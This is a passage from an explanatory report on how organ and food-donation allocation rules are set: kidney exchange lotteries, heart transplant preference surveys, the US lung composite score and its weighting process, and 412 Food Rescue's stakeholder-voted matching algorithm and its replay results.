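An exchange that wants to give every patient a chance could hold an open lottery instead. Chang and colleagues develop algorithms that choose at random among good solutions, setting the probabilities to make patients' chances as fair as possible. In the three-pair example, the patients in pairs 1 and 3 would each have a 50 per cent chance, without anyone needing to compare their ages or drinking habits.

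A lottery among the largest solutions can leave some patients with no chance of a kidney. In the four-pair example, the cycle of three is the only largest solution, so Q's patient would never get a kidney from that pool. With a type O patient and a type AB donor, Q is also among the hardest pairs to match. Chang and colleagues analyse a pool with the same structure and show how an exchange could give up some transplants for fairness. To make the lowest chance any patient has as high as possible, it should choose each option half the time, which gives up half a transplant on average. To maximise the product of everyone's chances, known as Nash social welfare, it should choose the cycle of three two-thirds of the time.

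They also prove that if cycles have at most three pairs, an exchange can include any patient who belongs to some cycle while losing no more than three transplants. Their simulations suggest that fairer lotteries can also shorten waiting times, and that shuffling the list of pairs before each run works about as well.

Freedman and colleagues' algorithm never reduces the number of transplants to make the allocation fairer. Treating as many patients as possible is also a moral judgement, one that many people would agree with but that neither survey asked about. A lottery also has a moral drawback for anyone who thinks a 30-year-old has a stronger claim than a 70-year-old.

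### Asking about results

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) object to asking people which of two patients should come first. They argue that this confuses means with ends, because people care about what an allocation system achieves, and computers are better than people at working out which decisions will achieve it.

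Twenty-six people from academic communities compared imaginary results for an entire heart transplant system. Each result consisted of six figures, including the years of life gained per donated heart, the share of waiting patients who survive a year and the transplant rate among disadvantaged patients. Participants answered about 40 questions on average, and weighted sums fitted to these answers correctly predicted 76 per cent of their answers to ten further questions. The comparisons are demanding, and those who gave up did so after about eight questions on average. The sample is also too small and too academic to represent the public.

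Still, the approach would suit kidney exchange. Researchers could show people the simulation results. Both policies match about 62 per cent of patients, but one matches healthy young patients nearly twice as often as older heavy drinkers who have had cancer, and most of this difference affects patients with hard-to-match blood types. After seeing this, someone who chose the younger patient in every pairwise comparison might still prefer the other policy.

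## How do organ allocation systems in operation set their weights?

Since March 2023, the United States has ranked patients waiting for a lung by a weighted sum, the same kind of formula that the prototypes' preference models use. To help choose the weights, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national waiting lists, surveyed people, asking them to compare goals such as urgency and survival. But it treated their answers as advice to a committee, which also relied on simulations and its own judgement.

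### From categories to one score

When someone dies and donates a lung, a computer produces a *match run*, a ranked list of the patients who could medically accept it. The organisation handling the donation offers the lung to the first patient on the list. If that patient's doctors decline, the lung is offered to the next patient.

Until 2023, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sorted lung patients into 36 categories by age, blood type and distance from the donor, and ranked them only within each category. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021), a briefing for OPTN's board, describes a problem this could cause at the boundaries between categories. A patient 249 nautical miles from the donor with an identical blood type would come before a much sicker patient 251 nautical miles away with a merely compatible one.

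*Continuous distribution* replaces the categories with a single score out of 100. It adds up points for five goals: treating urgent patients, achieving long survival after transplant, helping patients whose biology makes them hard to match, giving access to children and to people who once donated an organ, and placing organs efficiently. Federal law and regulations largely determine these goals. For example, they require OPTN to consider urgency and to avoid futile transplants, and they let a patient's location count only where another requirement makes it necessary.

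Each feature has a weight, which sets how many points are available, and a *rating scale*, which converts a patient's value for that feature into a share of those points. The survey covered only the weights.

### One patient's score

The table shows the score calculation for a hypothetical adult under the weights in force since 7 May 2026. The formulas come from the *Guide to Calculating Lung Composite Allocation Score* by the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, and from OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025).

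| Feature | This patient | Share of points | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Would live 146 of the next 365 days without a transplant | 24.6% | 23.61 | 5.80 |
| Survival after transplant | Would live 1,350 of the next 1,826 days | 73.9% | 23.61 | 17.46 |
| Blood type | O | 100% | 4.72 | 4.72 |
| Antibodies | Rule out 50% of donors | 9.1% | 4.72 | 0.43 |
| Height | Rules out 30% of donors | 3.0% | 4.72 | 0.14 |
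| Under 18 when listed | No | 0% | 18.89 | 0 |
| Prior living donor | No | 0% | 4.72 | 0 |
| Distance from donor | 250 nautical miles (463 km) | 86.0% | 15.00 | 12.90 |
| **Total** | | | | **41.45** |

Statistical models predict the two survival figures from the patient's diagnosis, age, need for oxygen and other medical data. If d is the predicted number of days without a transplant, the share of urgency points is

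(25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24

This curve is steep for patients who are close to death. If this patient could expect only 30 days instead of 146, her urgency points would rise from 5.80 to 17.89. Miller and Alcorn explain that one lost day is a quarter of the remaining opportunities for someone who can wait four days, but only a hundredth for someone who can wait 100. The scale for survival after transplant is a straight line because there the committee wanted every extra day of life to count the same.

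The weights also determine what it would take for one patient to overtake another. A 15-year-old with the same medical figures as this patient would score 18.89 points more. No adult could make up that difference through urgency alone, because the teenager gets 24.69 points for age and urgency combined, and an adult can get at most 23.61 for urgency. According to OPTN (2020), staff taught the lung committee to examine such "exchange rates" when it discussed the survey results. A hospital that thinks the score misrepresents a patient can ask a review board for more points.

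### Turning judgements into weights

OPTN used the *analytic hierarchy process*, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. Participants see two goals at a time, choose the more important one and rate how much more it matters, from 1 (equal) to 9 (extremely important).

Suppose a nurse comparing three goals judges urgency twice as important as survival after transplant, survival three times as important as a short journey, and urgency four times as important as a short journey. Each cell below shows how many times as important the row's goal is as the column's.

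| | Urgency | Survival | Short journey | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 56% |
| Survival | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 1.14 | 32% |
| Short journey | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.44 | 12% |

The geometric mean of a row is the cube root of its three numbers multiplied together. Dividing each mean by their total, 3.58, gives the weights. (Saaty's own method uses a matrix's principal eigenvector, which gives the same weights when there are three goals.)

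The nurse's answers don't quite fit together. If urgency is twice as important as survival and survival three times as important as a short journey, urgency should be six times as important as a short journey, and she said four. Saaty's *consistency check* measures how serious such mismatches are:

1. Multiply each number in the urgency row by the weight of the goal in its column and add the results. This gives 0.56 + 0.64 + 0.49 = 1.69, which is about 3.018 times the weight of urgency before rounding. The other rows give the same multiple. Perfectly consistent answers would give exactly 3, the number of goals.
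2. Subtract 3 and divide by 2, one less than the number of goals. The result is 0.009.
3. Divide by 0.58, the average result for random answers about three goals. This gives a consistency ratio of 0.016.

Saaty recommended accepting ratios below 0.1, so the nurse passes easily. If she had said that a short journey was four times as important as urgency, her preferences would have been circular and the ratio would have been 1.06, making her answers slightly less consistent than random ones. The ratio doesn't measure how carefully she thought, since someone who rates every pair as equal gets a perfect result.

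A common way to combine several people's judgements is, again, to take their geometric mean. If one person rates urgency three times as important as survival and another rates it a third as important, the combined judgement is 1, meaning the two are equally important. As with the averaged model in the vehicle prototype, the result can look like indifference when people disagree strongly.

In the analytic hierarchy process, people state directly how strong their preferences are, which they did not do in the kidney prototype's survey. But an answer such as "three times as important" is hard to interpret unless people know the range of cases they are comparing. For example, urgency may matter far more than a ten-mile difference in distance but less than a 4,000-mile difference, if a lung would be useless after such a journey.

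### What the lung community wanted

The lung exercise ran from August to early October 2020. Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise*, reports that 196 people took part, spending eight minutes on average. Staff at transplant hospitals made up 44 per cent of participants, and a patient group that included recipients' relatives made up 31 per cent. Participants compared six goals in pairs and answered a further question about two kinds of efficiency.

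Every group ranked children in the top half. Only hospital staff ranked urgency first. Staff of organ procurement organisations, which recover organs and arrange their transport, ranked prior living donors first, while every other group ranked them last or second to last. Procurement staff also cared more about efficiency than any other group, perhaps because they deal with the practical problems themselves.

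The groups also differed on how to balance urgency against survival after transplant. The old score gave urgency two-thirds of the combined weight and survival one-third. Hospital staff came closest to this, at 56 to 44 per cent, while the general public nearly reversed it, at 36 to 64. Opinions also varied widely within groups. Some patients and some hospital staff gave extreme answers in favour of urgency and others in favour of survival, so their averages were moderate.

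One participant objected to the question itself, arguing that patients should be compared by how much longer they would live with a transplant than without one. The United Kingdom ranks many adults waiting for a liver in roughly this way. Under a national scheme introduced in 2018, a statistical model predicts each patient's survival over the next five years with the available liver and without it, and the patient with the largest difference gets the first offer. Nobody has to weight urgency against survival, since a day of life counts the same in both predictions. But stopping the calculation at five years is still a moral choice, because a 25-year-old who might gain decades can't score higher than an older patient who would gain the full five years.

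### From the survey to the policy

Alcorn told the lung committee that the exercise was not a public opinion survey and that the committee should read participants' comments alongside the numbers. The committee had also done the exercise, and OPTN had hired a research firm to estimate from past match runs the weights implied by the old rules. The table compares these results with the weights the board adopted in December 2021 and those in force since May 2026. The committee's results come from OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Development* (2021).

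| Goal | Old rules (estimated) | Community | Committee | Adopted 2021 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7% | 18% | 29% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Survival after transplant | 3% | 19% | 13% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Hard-to-match biology | 5% | 18% | 17% | 15% | 14.2% |
| Age | 4% | 22% | 31% | 20% | 18.9% |
| Prior living donors | – | 11% | 4% | 5% | 4.7% |
| Short distance | 81% | 10% | 6% | 10% | 15% |

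The community column gives six groups of participants equal influence, whatever their size, and adds up to 98 as published. The 4 per cent for age under the old rules favoured adults, who came before children for lungs from adult donors. Alcorn explains that the 81 per cent for distance compares a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, and that over more realistic distances the figure was far lower, though distance still mattered most.

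The committee then asked the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which analyses national transplant data, to simulate possible policies. Two of the first four scenarios gave biology, children, living donors and efficiency the same weights as the committee's exercise, and differed only in how they divided the rest between urgency and survival. One kept the old ratio of two to one, while the other weighted them equally to reflect the community's answers. The remaining two scenarios put much more weight on distance or on biology.

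Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used optimisation to explore the trade-offs between goals. They found that raising the weight for children above 20 per cent, the figure the committee chose, did little to improve children's transplant rates. A weight above 10 per cent for blood type could overcompensate, leaving patients with types A and AB worse off than those with types O and B. The committee kept that weight at 5 per cent.

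Six more scenarios followed, in which efficiency had a weight of 10, 15 or 20 per cent. The table shows the simulated results for the old rules, the scenario the committee chose and two alternatives.

| | Old rules | Chosen: efficiency 10%, equal ratio | Efficiency 20%, equal ratio | Efficiency 10%, two-to-one ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths on the waiting list | 435 | 260 | 280 | 231 |
| Died within two years of transplant | 23.4% | 23.4% | 24.1% | 23.7% |
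| Median distance (nautical miles) | 195 | 353 | 236 | 345 |

Giving urgency twice the weight of survival after transplant led to the fewest deaths on the waiting list but slightly more deaths after transplant. Miller and Alcorn report that equal weights gave the best combined survival. During the public consultation, some people objected that doctors can predict survival on the waiting list more reliably than survival after transplant, but the committee kept the weights equal.

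The committee openly departed from the survey on prior living donors, giving this factor a weight of 5 per cent. It did so because these patients very rarely need a lung, because a higher weight would mean reducing the weight of another goal, and because it thought the urgency calculation would already reflect any harm from the earlier donation.

In other places the survey's influence is harder to trace. Miller and Alcorn write that the community wanted urgency and survival to make up about a quarter of the score each, but the published results with equally weighted groups are 18 and 19 per cent. They also write that participants gave biology about 40 per cent, but those results show 18. With the 20 per cent they report for children, their figures add up to about 110 per cent. The committee's decisions had other support, but a reader of the briefing could easily think the survey backed them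 more precisely than it did.

### What happened after 2023

The new score took effect on 9 March 2023. According to HRSA, the lung transplant rate had risen by 16 per cent after one year. The simulations had predicted a lower rate per year of waiting, because patients who could safely wait longer would do so. The rise is encouraging, but it comes from a before-and-after comparison, so other developments, such as more donors, could account for some of it.

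Patients with type O blood faced a disadvantage that the simulations had not led the committee to prevent. As with kidneys, they can receive lungs only from type O donors, who make up about half of lung donors, but they compete with everyone else for those lungs. OPTN corrected this in September 2023 by changing the rating scale for blood type, and three months later HRSA reported more transplants for type O patients.

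The weight for blood type was 5 per cent both before and after the correction. The scales for biology rise steeply only for patients incompatible with nearly all donors. On the curve OPTN uses for height and antibodies, being incompatible with half of donors earns 9 per cent of the points. The current blood type scale is stretched so that type O patients get all the points for blood type. Survey participants could not have asked for this change, because the survey didn't ask how to convert a blood type into points.

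*Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a 2026 review, finds that access appears to have improved for short patients, women and some patients with antibodies against many donors. Type O patients, those with the most antibodies and those at cautious hospitals are still at a disadvantage. Lungs also travel further, as the simulations had predicted.

### More weight on distance

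Organ procurement organisations sometimes skip patients on the match run, which is called *allocation out of sequence*. In October 2025, HRSA reported that this had become more common for lungs since the new score began. OPTN's board responded on 20 November with an emergency decision to raise the weight on distance from 10 to 15 per cent and cut all the others in proportion. It hoped that shorter journeys and fewer hospitals near the top of each list would make the ranking easier to follow.

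The evidence that the score caused the problem is fairly weak. Yu (2026), in *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?*, reports that 4,595 kidneys went out of sequence in 2024, at least ten times as many as in 2020. Kidney allocation had not moved to continuous distribution, so something other than a composite score must have driven that increase, and it may have affected lungs as well.

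The board also replaced the distance scale. Under the old formulas, a patient 1,000 nautical miles from the donor scored about 1.5 points less than one 250 nautical miles away. Under the new formula, the gap is 9.15 points, about six times as large. The weight rose only by half, so most of the increase comes from the new scale.

This can reverse the order of two patients. A second patient might resemble the one in the worked example but have only 90 days to live without a transplant and be 1,000 miles from the donor. Under the 2021 weights, her greater urgency earned her 4.6 extra points, which easily outweighed the distance. It now earns her 4.3, and she ranks almost five points below the patient who is closer and can wait longer.

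The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and other patient groups protested that the board appeared to have overridden unanimous recommendations from the lung committee. They also argued that the problem of out-of-sequence allocation had largely resolved itself for lungs. A commenter on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* added that early modelling had suggested more deaths among high-risk patients on the waiting list, and criticised the board for acting before any public consultation. According to HRSA (2026), the weights took effect in May 2026 and the consultation stayed open until 3 July. The weights expire after a year unless the board makes them permanent.

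The board replaced the 10 per cent weight, the one that had matched the community's answer most closely. Because the exercise was only advisory, the board didn't need to repeat it. OPTN could therefore react quickly to a practical problem, but the people who had helped set the weight had no say in the change until it was in force.

### The kidney exercise

OPTN ran a similar exercise for kidneys from January to March 2022. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) reports 431 participants, more than twice as many as for lungs. Only 10 per cent were patients, while 65 per cent were hospital staff and 1 per cent were members of the general public.

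This time the questions described each goal as a patient. Urgency became a patient who could no longer have dialysis, for instance, and efficiency became a patient a short drive from the donor's hospital. The exercise therefore looked more like Freedman and colleagues' survey, though each patient had only one known feature and stood for a goal. There were eight such profiles:

- a patient with no access to dialysis
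- a patient likely to benefit from the kidney for a long time
- a patient who is extremely hard to match
- a child
- a prior living donor
- a patient who has waited 10 to 15 years
- a patient who needs a kidney after a liver transplant
- a patient very near the donor.

Participants ranked the patient without dialysis first and the nearby patient last. They preferred prior living donors to people who had waited 10 to 15 years, and preferred both children and hard-to-match patients to those with the best expected survival. Four days into the exercise, OPTN reworded the description of the nearby patient to make clear that the alternative would involve a very long flight, which participants had to know to judge how much nearness mattered.

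Their comments show how difficult it is to compare people by a single feature. One wanted to know whether the urgent patient's own behaviour had contributed to the emergency, which is close to the judgement about heavy drinking in Freedman and colleagues' survey. Another pointed out that a child would normally be expected to live longer after a transplant, so choosing between a child and a patient with good expected survival made little sense. Several said that distance should count more for lower-quality kidneys, which tolerate long journeys less well, but this is impossible in a score that gives distance the same weight for every kidney.

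Faster software has since made it much easier to explore the possible weights. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* describes a program that simulates a year of kidney allocation in about 15 seconds, where the network's earlier software took more than six hours. Its developers simulated 50,000 policies and built a website where committee members could compare the results and search for policies that balanced several objectives. This resembles what Zilberstein and colleagues recommend for hearts, because the people choosing the weights can see what each choice would achieve. The website was for committee members, however, and the 431 participants had compared the goals without seeing any results.

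Kidney allocation still doesn't use a composite score. In September 2023, the board told the kidney and pancreas committees to consider how any new system would affect the number of donated organs that go unused. The committees asked whether simulations could predict this and received an answer in November 2024. In spring 2026, HRSA still listed the framework and the modelling as in progress, with a policy proposal to follow. The eight goals that participants compared in 2022 did not include reducing the number of unused kidneys, although some participants raised it in their comments.

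## How did a food charity's stakeholders build a matching algorithm, and what did it change?

Lee and colleagues spent a year building a matching algorithm with 412 Food Rescue's staff, food donors, drivers and recipients. They modelled each participant's preferences and combined the models' votes to choose where a donation should go. When the researchers replayed past donations, the algorithm spread food more evenly than the charity's staff had and sent more of it to poor neighbourhoods, without longer trips. But there is no public record of the charity using the algorithm for real donations, and its dispatchers' current tool works differently.

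### How a donation travels

A donor, such as a grocery store or a school dining service, reports surplus food to 412 Food Rescue. A dispatcher decides which charities to call. Once one agrees, the trip appears in an app, where a volunteer claims it before picking up the food and driving it to the charity. The organisation had rescued about three million pounds of food by the time of the study. Axios' *Pittsburgh food rescue scales up as hunger deepens* (2025) reports that 412 Food Rescue's app, which about two dozen organisations now use, has helped rescue 250 million pounds over ten years.

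412 Food Rescue wanted an algorithm to reduce dispatchers' work and correct an imbalance in which a fifth of recipients received 70 per cent of donations. Lee and colleagues asked stakeholders to decide how to weigh need against distance. Short trips suit volunteers but tend to favour charities in wealthier areas. Longer trips can reach poorer neighbourhoods, but staff must find volunteers willing to drive them. Everyone takes part voluntarily, so the charity could lose drivers, donors or recipients if one group thinks a rule is unfair.

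The charity emailed its contacts to find participants. Three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors took part. A couple who answered together counted as one volunteer. The three staff members were the only people who oversaw matching, and the eight recipients represented about 2 per cent of the eligible organisations. All but one of the participants were white, and most of those who described their education had a degree. The people who eat the food did not take part. Fifteen participants completed every individual session, and eight dropped out because their jobs or schedules changed.

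### Session one: comparing charities

In the first session, participants compared randomly generated charities described by eight features.

| Feature | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Travel time from the donor | 0 to over 60 minutes |
| Size of the charity | 0 to 1,000 clients a month |
| Access to fresh food in the neighbourhood | Normal, low or extremely low |
| Median household income in the neighbourhood | $0 to over $100,000 |
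| Poverty rate in the neighbourhood | 0 to 60% |
| Last donation | 1 to 12 weeks ago, or never |
| Donations in the past three months | 0 to 12 carloads |
| Type of food | Common (bread, produce) or less common (meat, dairy, prepared food) |

Each person answered 40 to 50 questions in about an hour while thinking aloud. This is a much better basis for individual models than in the vehicle prototype, which had about 14 answers per person and 23 features.

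Because participants thought aloud, the researchers could also see where they were unsure. Some felt they were applying their own rules inconsistently, especially in the first few questions. One volunteer sometimes favoured large charities and sometimes small ones before deciding that size should not matter.

### Session two: writing a rule by hand

Participants then each wrote a scoring rule. They used printed cards and notes to assign points to different values of each feature, and the charity with the most points would get the donation. For example, someone might give 20 points for a trip under 15 minutes, 10 for one under half an hour and none for anything longer. They tried the rule on three to five new comparisons and changed it if they disliked the result. Thirteen of them then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain their learned models, because writing the rule had clarified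 or changed their views.

The two methods sometimes brought out different priorities. One staff member wrote a rule that favoured charities in poor neighbourhoods, but when she compared pairs of charities, she thought about the day's work and put more weight on travel time. Other participants said the comparisons felt emotional because they brought real organisations to mind, and one found writing a rule "robotic". Lee and colleagues suggest that rule-writing may draw out people's ideals, while comparisons draw out what they think is workable. If so, whoever picks the method also influences the policy.

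The researchers dealt with this by showing each person both results and letting them choose. The staff member kept the model learned from her comparisons. She liked her written rule as a way to push herself beyond operational thinking, but judged that travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice.

### Session three: choosing between the two models

Before the third session, all participants answered the same 50 new comparisons, which the researchers used to test how often each model predicted the person's choice. They then showed each participant graphs of both models, labelled only X and Y, and went through every question on which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Participants learned which model was which only after choosing one.

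Ten of the 15 chose the learned model and five chose their written rule. One of the ten didn't answer the test questions, so the table covers 14 people.

| Group | People tested | Learned model, average accuracy | Written rule, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 2 | 92% | 77% |
| Recipient organisations | 5 | 85% | 78% |
| Volunteers | 5 | 77% | 82% |
| Donors | 2 | 82% | 68% |
| All | 14 | 83% | 78% |

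The learned models were 56 to 94 per cent accurate, and the written rules were 68 to 92 per cent accurate. The learned model did better for ten people, and the two tied for one. The written rule did better for three people, all of them volunteers. For one of these volunteers, the learned model got 28 of the 50 questions right, barely better than chance, while the written rule got 40. Lee and colleagues noticed that learned models tended to do badly when participants said they had answered inconsistently.

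Each participant answered 50 questions, so a gap of a few percentage points could easily be chance. The test also favoured the learned models, because it used the same kind of question that had trained them and many participants had retrained theirs after writing their rule. The average of 83 per cent is somewhat lower than the 90 per cent or so that Kahng, Lee and colleagues used in their analysis of prediction errors, though the models people chose may have done better than average.

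The director of a shelter and food pantry chose a written rule that predicted 38 of his 50 answers over a learned model that predicted 45. He thought a policy should follow from principles, not from decisions about individual cases, and he trusted neither his own pairwise answers nor a model built from them. The model's higher accuracy did not persuade him, because it only meant that the model reproduced those answers better. The same objection applies to the vehicle and kidney prototypes, whose respondents had no chance to raise it.

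The other four who chose their written rule said it handled the features better. A learned model might add points steadily as a charity got bigger, even if the participant it represented didn't want that. Kahng (2021), in *Computational Perspectives on Democracy*, explains that several participants preferred medium-sized charities, since a single carload suits them best. A weighted sum can't express this, because it can only rise or fall with size. Curves that could represent such a peak predicted answers slightly less well than the weighted sum, as did the other flexible models the researchers tried. Kahng also suggests letting people mark a preference as strong or weak, or say they have none, which would make the questions easier and the answers more informative.

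### Dividing the votes

The algorithm uses a Borda count to combine the models. Lee and colleagues explained this method to five participants at a workshop and asked the others about it in interviews. The researchers avoided the words "democratic" and "equal", but several participants called the method democratic. Three participants found it hard to think of an alternative, and one of them accepted the method for that reason.

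All but one participant thought some groups should have more influence than others. The researchers averaged the shares of influence that participants proposed for each group, then divided each group's share equally among its members.

| Group | Share of 100 votes | Participants | Votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | 3 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | 8 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 19 | 6 | 3.2 |
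| Donors | 11 | 6 | 1.8 |

One staff member thus has about as much influence as five recipient organisations. Thirteen of the 15 people asked gave the staff the largest share, because staff run the service and know all of it. Fourteen, including the donors themselves, put donors last or tied for last. Donors' involvement ends when the food leaves the building.

These shares can change who gets the food. Suppose all three staff models place a nearby charity ten places above a poorer one further away, and everyone else's models place the poorer charity eight places above the nearby one. Each place is worth one point per vote. The staff's 46 votes give the nearby charity 46 × 10 = 460 points, and the other 54 votes give the poorer one 54 × 8 = 432, so the nearby charity wins. If each participant had one vote, the poorer charity would win by 160 points to 30.

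The staff's models put much more weight on travel time and the date of the last donation than on other features, while those of donors, recipients and volunteers spread the weight fairly evenly over everything except size. Still, every group's average model had distance among its top three features and favoured poorer areas over richer ones, so the groups disagreed mostly about how much weight each feature should get.

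The vote includes a model for each of the 23 participants, even the eight who left early and never chose between a learned model and a written rule. Lee and colleagues report that these eight models correctly predicted about 82 per cent of answers held back from training. But these participants didn't check their models as the others did. They were four of the six donors, three recipients and one volunteer, so roughly 20 of the 100 votes came from models that nobody had approved.

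### What the dispatcher sees

The algorithm doesn't send the food anywhere by itself. For each donation, it shows the dispatcher the twelve highest-ranked charities, with three kinds of explanation:

- the charity's Borda score compared with the highest possible score
- its average rank among the models of each stakeholder group
- any feature on which it is in the top tenth of all recipients, such as a very high poverty rate.

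If 100 charities are eligible, and one of them averages 10th place with staff, 20th with recipients, 30th with volunteers and 40th with donors, it gets 90, 80, 70 and 60 points from those groups. Weighting the points by group gives a score of 46 × 90 + 24 × 80 + 19 × 70 + 11 × 60 = 8,050 out of a possible 9,900. A dispatcher can therefore see which groups raised a charity's position on the list and which lowered it.

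Almost everyone was glad that a person would make the final choice. A staff member pointed out that a dispatcher might know something no database would contain, such as that someone at one charity loves peaches and bakes pies with them. Others hoped the list would limit favouritism by dispatchers. These aims conflict, because a dispatcher who is free to use such knowledge can also keep calling the same few charities.

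Seven participants wanted to see each group's first choice as well, because it often wasn't among the twelve. This is typical of the Borda count, which favors charities that many models rank fairly high over those that one group ranks first and others rank low.

### Replaying 1,760 donations

Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on five months of past donations, from March to August 2018. The donations came from 169 donors, and the staff had sent them to 277 of the 380 eligible organisations. The table compares the staff's decisions with the algorithm's.

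| | Staff | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations | 68 | 42 |
| Median number of donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the half that received least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median neighbourhood poverty rate | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median neighbourhood household income | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

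The Gini index is 0 when every organisation receives the same number of donations and 100 when one receives them all. Choosing at random among the organisations that were open and could take the food gave an index of 32, probably close to the lowest possible under those constraints. But random choice doesn't favour poor neighbourhoods, and the staff hadn't favoured them either. The donations they allocated roughly matched the mix of neighbourhoods that the organisations serve. The algorithm sent noticeably more food to areas where about half the residents are poor.

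The algorithm did better than the staff on both need and distance, even though it was designed to trade one against the other, probably because the staff's choices were not the best available on either count. A busy dispatcher thinks of a few familiar charities, while the algorithm compares every eligible one and can often find one that is both closer and in a poorer area. Once it has made these easy improvements, sending more food to poor areas would presumably require longer trips.

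### What the replay leaves out

In the replay, every charity accepts the food it is offered. Real charities sometimes refuse because their refrigerator is full or they already have enough bread. According to Food Rescue Hero, donations on a busy day often went to the first charity that answered the phone or to one that reliably took whatever was on offer. The staff's recorded decisions reflect these refusals and unanswered calls but the algorithm's don't, which may explain some of the gap in the Gini index.

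In the replay, every trip also has a driver, but real trips depend on volunteers, who are unevenly spread. Tang, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Budget Bandit for Food Rescue Volunteer Engagement*, describe a central region with 720 volunteers nearby and a north-western one with only 85. A donation that the algorithm sends to a poor neighbourhood does no good if nobody will drive it there. The shorter median distance makes this less worrying on average, but we can learn little from a median about the hardest trips.

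The replay also leaves out the dispatcher, who in practice would choose from the list of twelve and might go back to picking the ones they already know.

The Gini index gives every organisation equal weight, whatever its size. One participant came from an after-school programme with 20 clients a month and another from a food pantry with 500. A carload of 60 meals provides three meals per client at the first and about an eighth of a meal at the second, so equal numbers of donations per organisation can be very unequal per person. The measure of need is also indirect, because it describes an organisation's neighbourhood, not its clients. The poverty rate around the pantry is only 5 per cent, but its clients are probably poorer than their neighbours.

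The most important gap is that Lee and colleagues compared the vote only with the staff's choices and with random choice. A computer that picked a nearby charity with no donations in the past month might also have spread donations much more evenly than the staff did. Yuan, Lo and colleagues (2019) used data from the same organisation to design a matching algorithm that made the distribution much fairer without stakeholder models. The replay is good evidence that a systematic ranking can improve on hurried human choices, but it is no evidence that the improvement came from asking 23 people and letting their models vote.

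### What taking part changed

The case for the vote therefore rests more on how it changed people's views of the algorithm and the charity. Everyone interviewed by Lee and colleagues said that the charity's openness to different groups made the algorithm seem fairer and more trustworthy. Eight people thought better of the charity, some because they had experienced how hard the decisions are. Four said they were more motivated to work with it. One volunteer, who had doubted that an algorithm could help with such a complicated problem, trusted it "wholeheartedly" after seeing how well the models predicted the volunteer's own answers.

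Another volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing from the averaged models that the staff gave little weight to food access, income and poverty, the factors that mattered most to her. She concluded that the staff held different principles from hers. She also worried that other participants might have put less effort into their models than she had. She still trusted the algorithm and thought it fair, but was glad that a person would oversee it. Showing people one another's models can evidently damage trust as well as build it, though her reaction was arguably reasonable, since the information was accurate.

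The staff had been matching donations by their own readings of the charity's mission. From the models, they learned that some of them preferred medium-sized organisations and others large ones, and that they weighted poverty, income and food access differently. An organisation's chance of getting a donation could therefore have depended on who was working that day. Some volunteers cared mainly about short trips, as the staff had assumed, but others gave the recipients' needs just as much weight. One staff member wondered whether she had only been hearing from the people who complained.

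A charity could make these discoveries without ever running the algorithm. It could build the models, discuss the differences and then write an ordinary policy, which Lee and colleagues also suggest as a use for their method.

The evidence about trust is weaker. The participants had volunteered, and the people who interviewed them about the algorithm were from the team that built it. The study had no comparison group that saw the same recommendations without having helped to make them. A dining manager said he considered the algorithm fair partly because he had come to know and trust the researchers. The hundreds of organisations that didn't take part had no chance to get to know them, and Lee and colleagues did not test whether those organisations would trust a system that others had helped to build.

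### Was it ever used?

Lee and colleagues built the dispatcher's screen into the software that 412 Food Rescue was already using, and in 2019 they named a trial with real donations as their next step. Two years later, Kahng's thesis still described the trial as a next step. In the lecture *Social Choice and AI* (2026), Procaccia, another member of the team, presents the results on past donations but none from the field. If the charity ever used the models for real donations, nobody seems to have published the results.

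Food Rescue Hero made a tool called Suggested Nonprofits widely available to dispatchers in 2024. Like the prototype, it gives the dispatcher a ranked list to choose from, but the ranking depends on distance and the time since the last donation rather than on a vote.

The staff's models had weighted these two features most heavily. The ranking leaves out the neighbourhood's income, poverty and access to food, which mattered so much to the volunteer who lost trust in the charity. Food Rescue Hero says it would like to add data on food insecurity, but that gaps in the data for some of its partner organisations' areas would make the benefits uneven. That is a fair reason for leaving out food insecurity data, but it doesn't fully explain the absence of poverty and income, since the prototype took both from the census, which covers the whole United States.

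Partner organisations across North America can use the simpler tool without first spending a year interviewing their stakeholders. Its developers can also adapt it to problems the eight features left out. It accounts for whether a charity has a refrigerator and enough storage space, and each partner can decide whether to include charities whose storage details are missing. The lead dispatcher in Pittsburgh says the tool helps experienced staff spread donations to newer and underserved charities and makes new staff easier to train.

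In *People Over Algorithms*, Ridge, the platform's director of partner success, reports that the quarter of sites that had received the fewest donations have doubled the number they receive since the launch. This is encouraging, but the article gives no figures or comparison group. Sites that start with one or two donations can easily double that number, the whole platform has been growing, and a group picked for having received very little would probably receive somewhat more later anyway.

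Ridge also argues for keeping people in charge of matching. Dispatchers know that a shelter is crowded because it's raining, or that a manager leaves every Tuesday at 2:30 to fetch her daughter from school. Ridge rejects both full automation and a "bulletin board" where charities would claim donations themselves, because the board would favour organisations with staff free to watch it. A preference model can't account for details like the rain or the school run unless someone records them as features, and by then the food may have spoiled.

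### Finding the drivers

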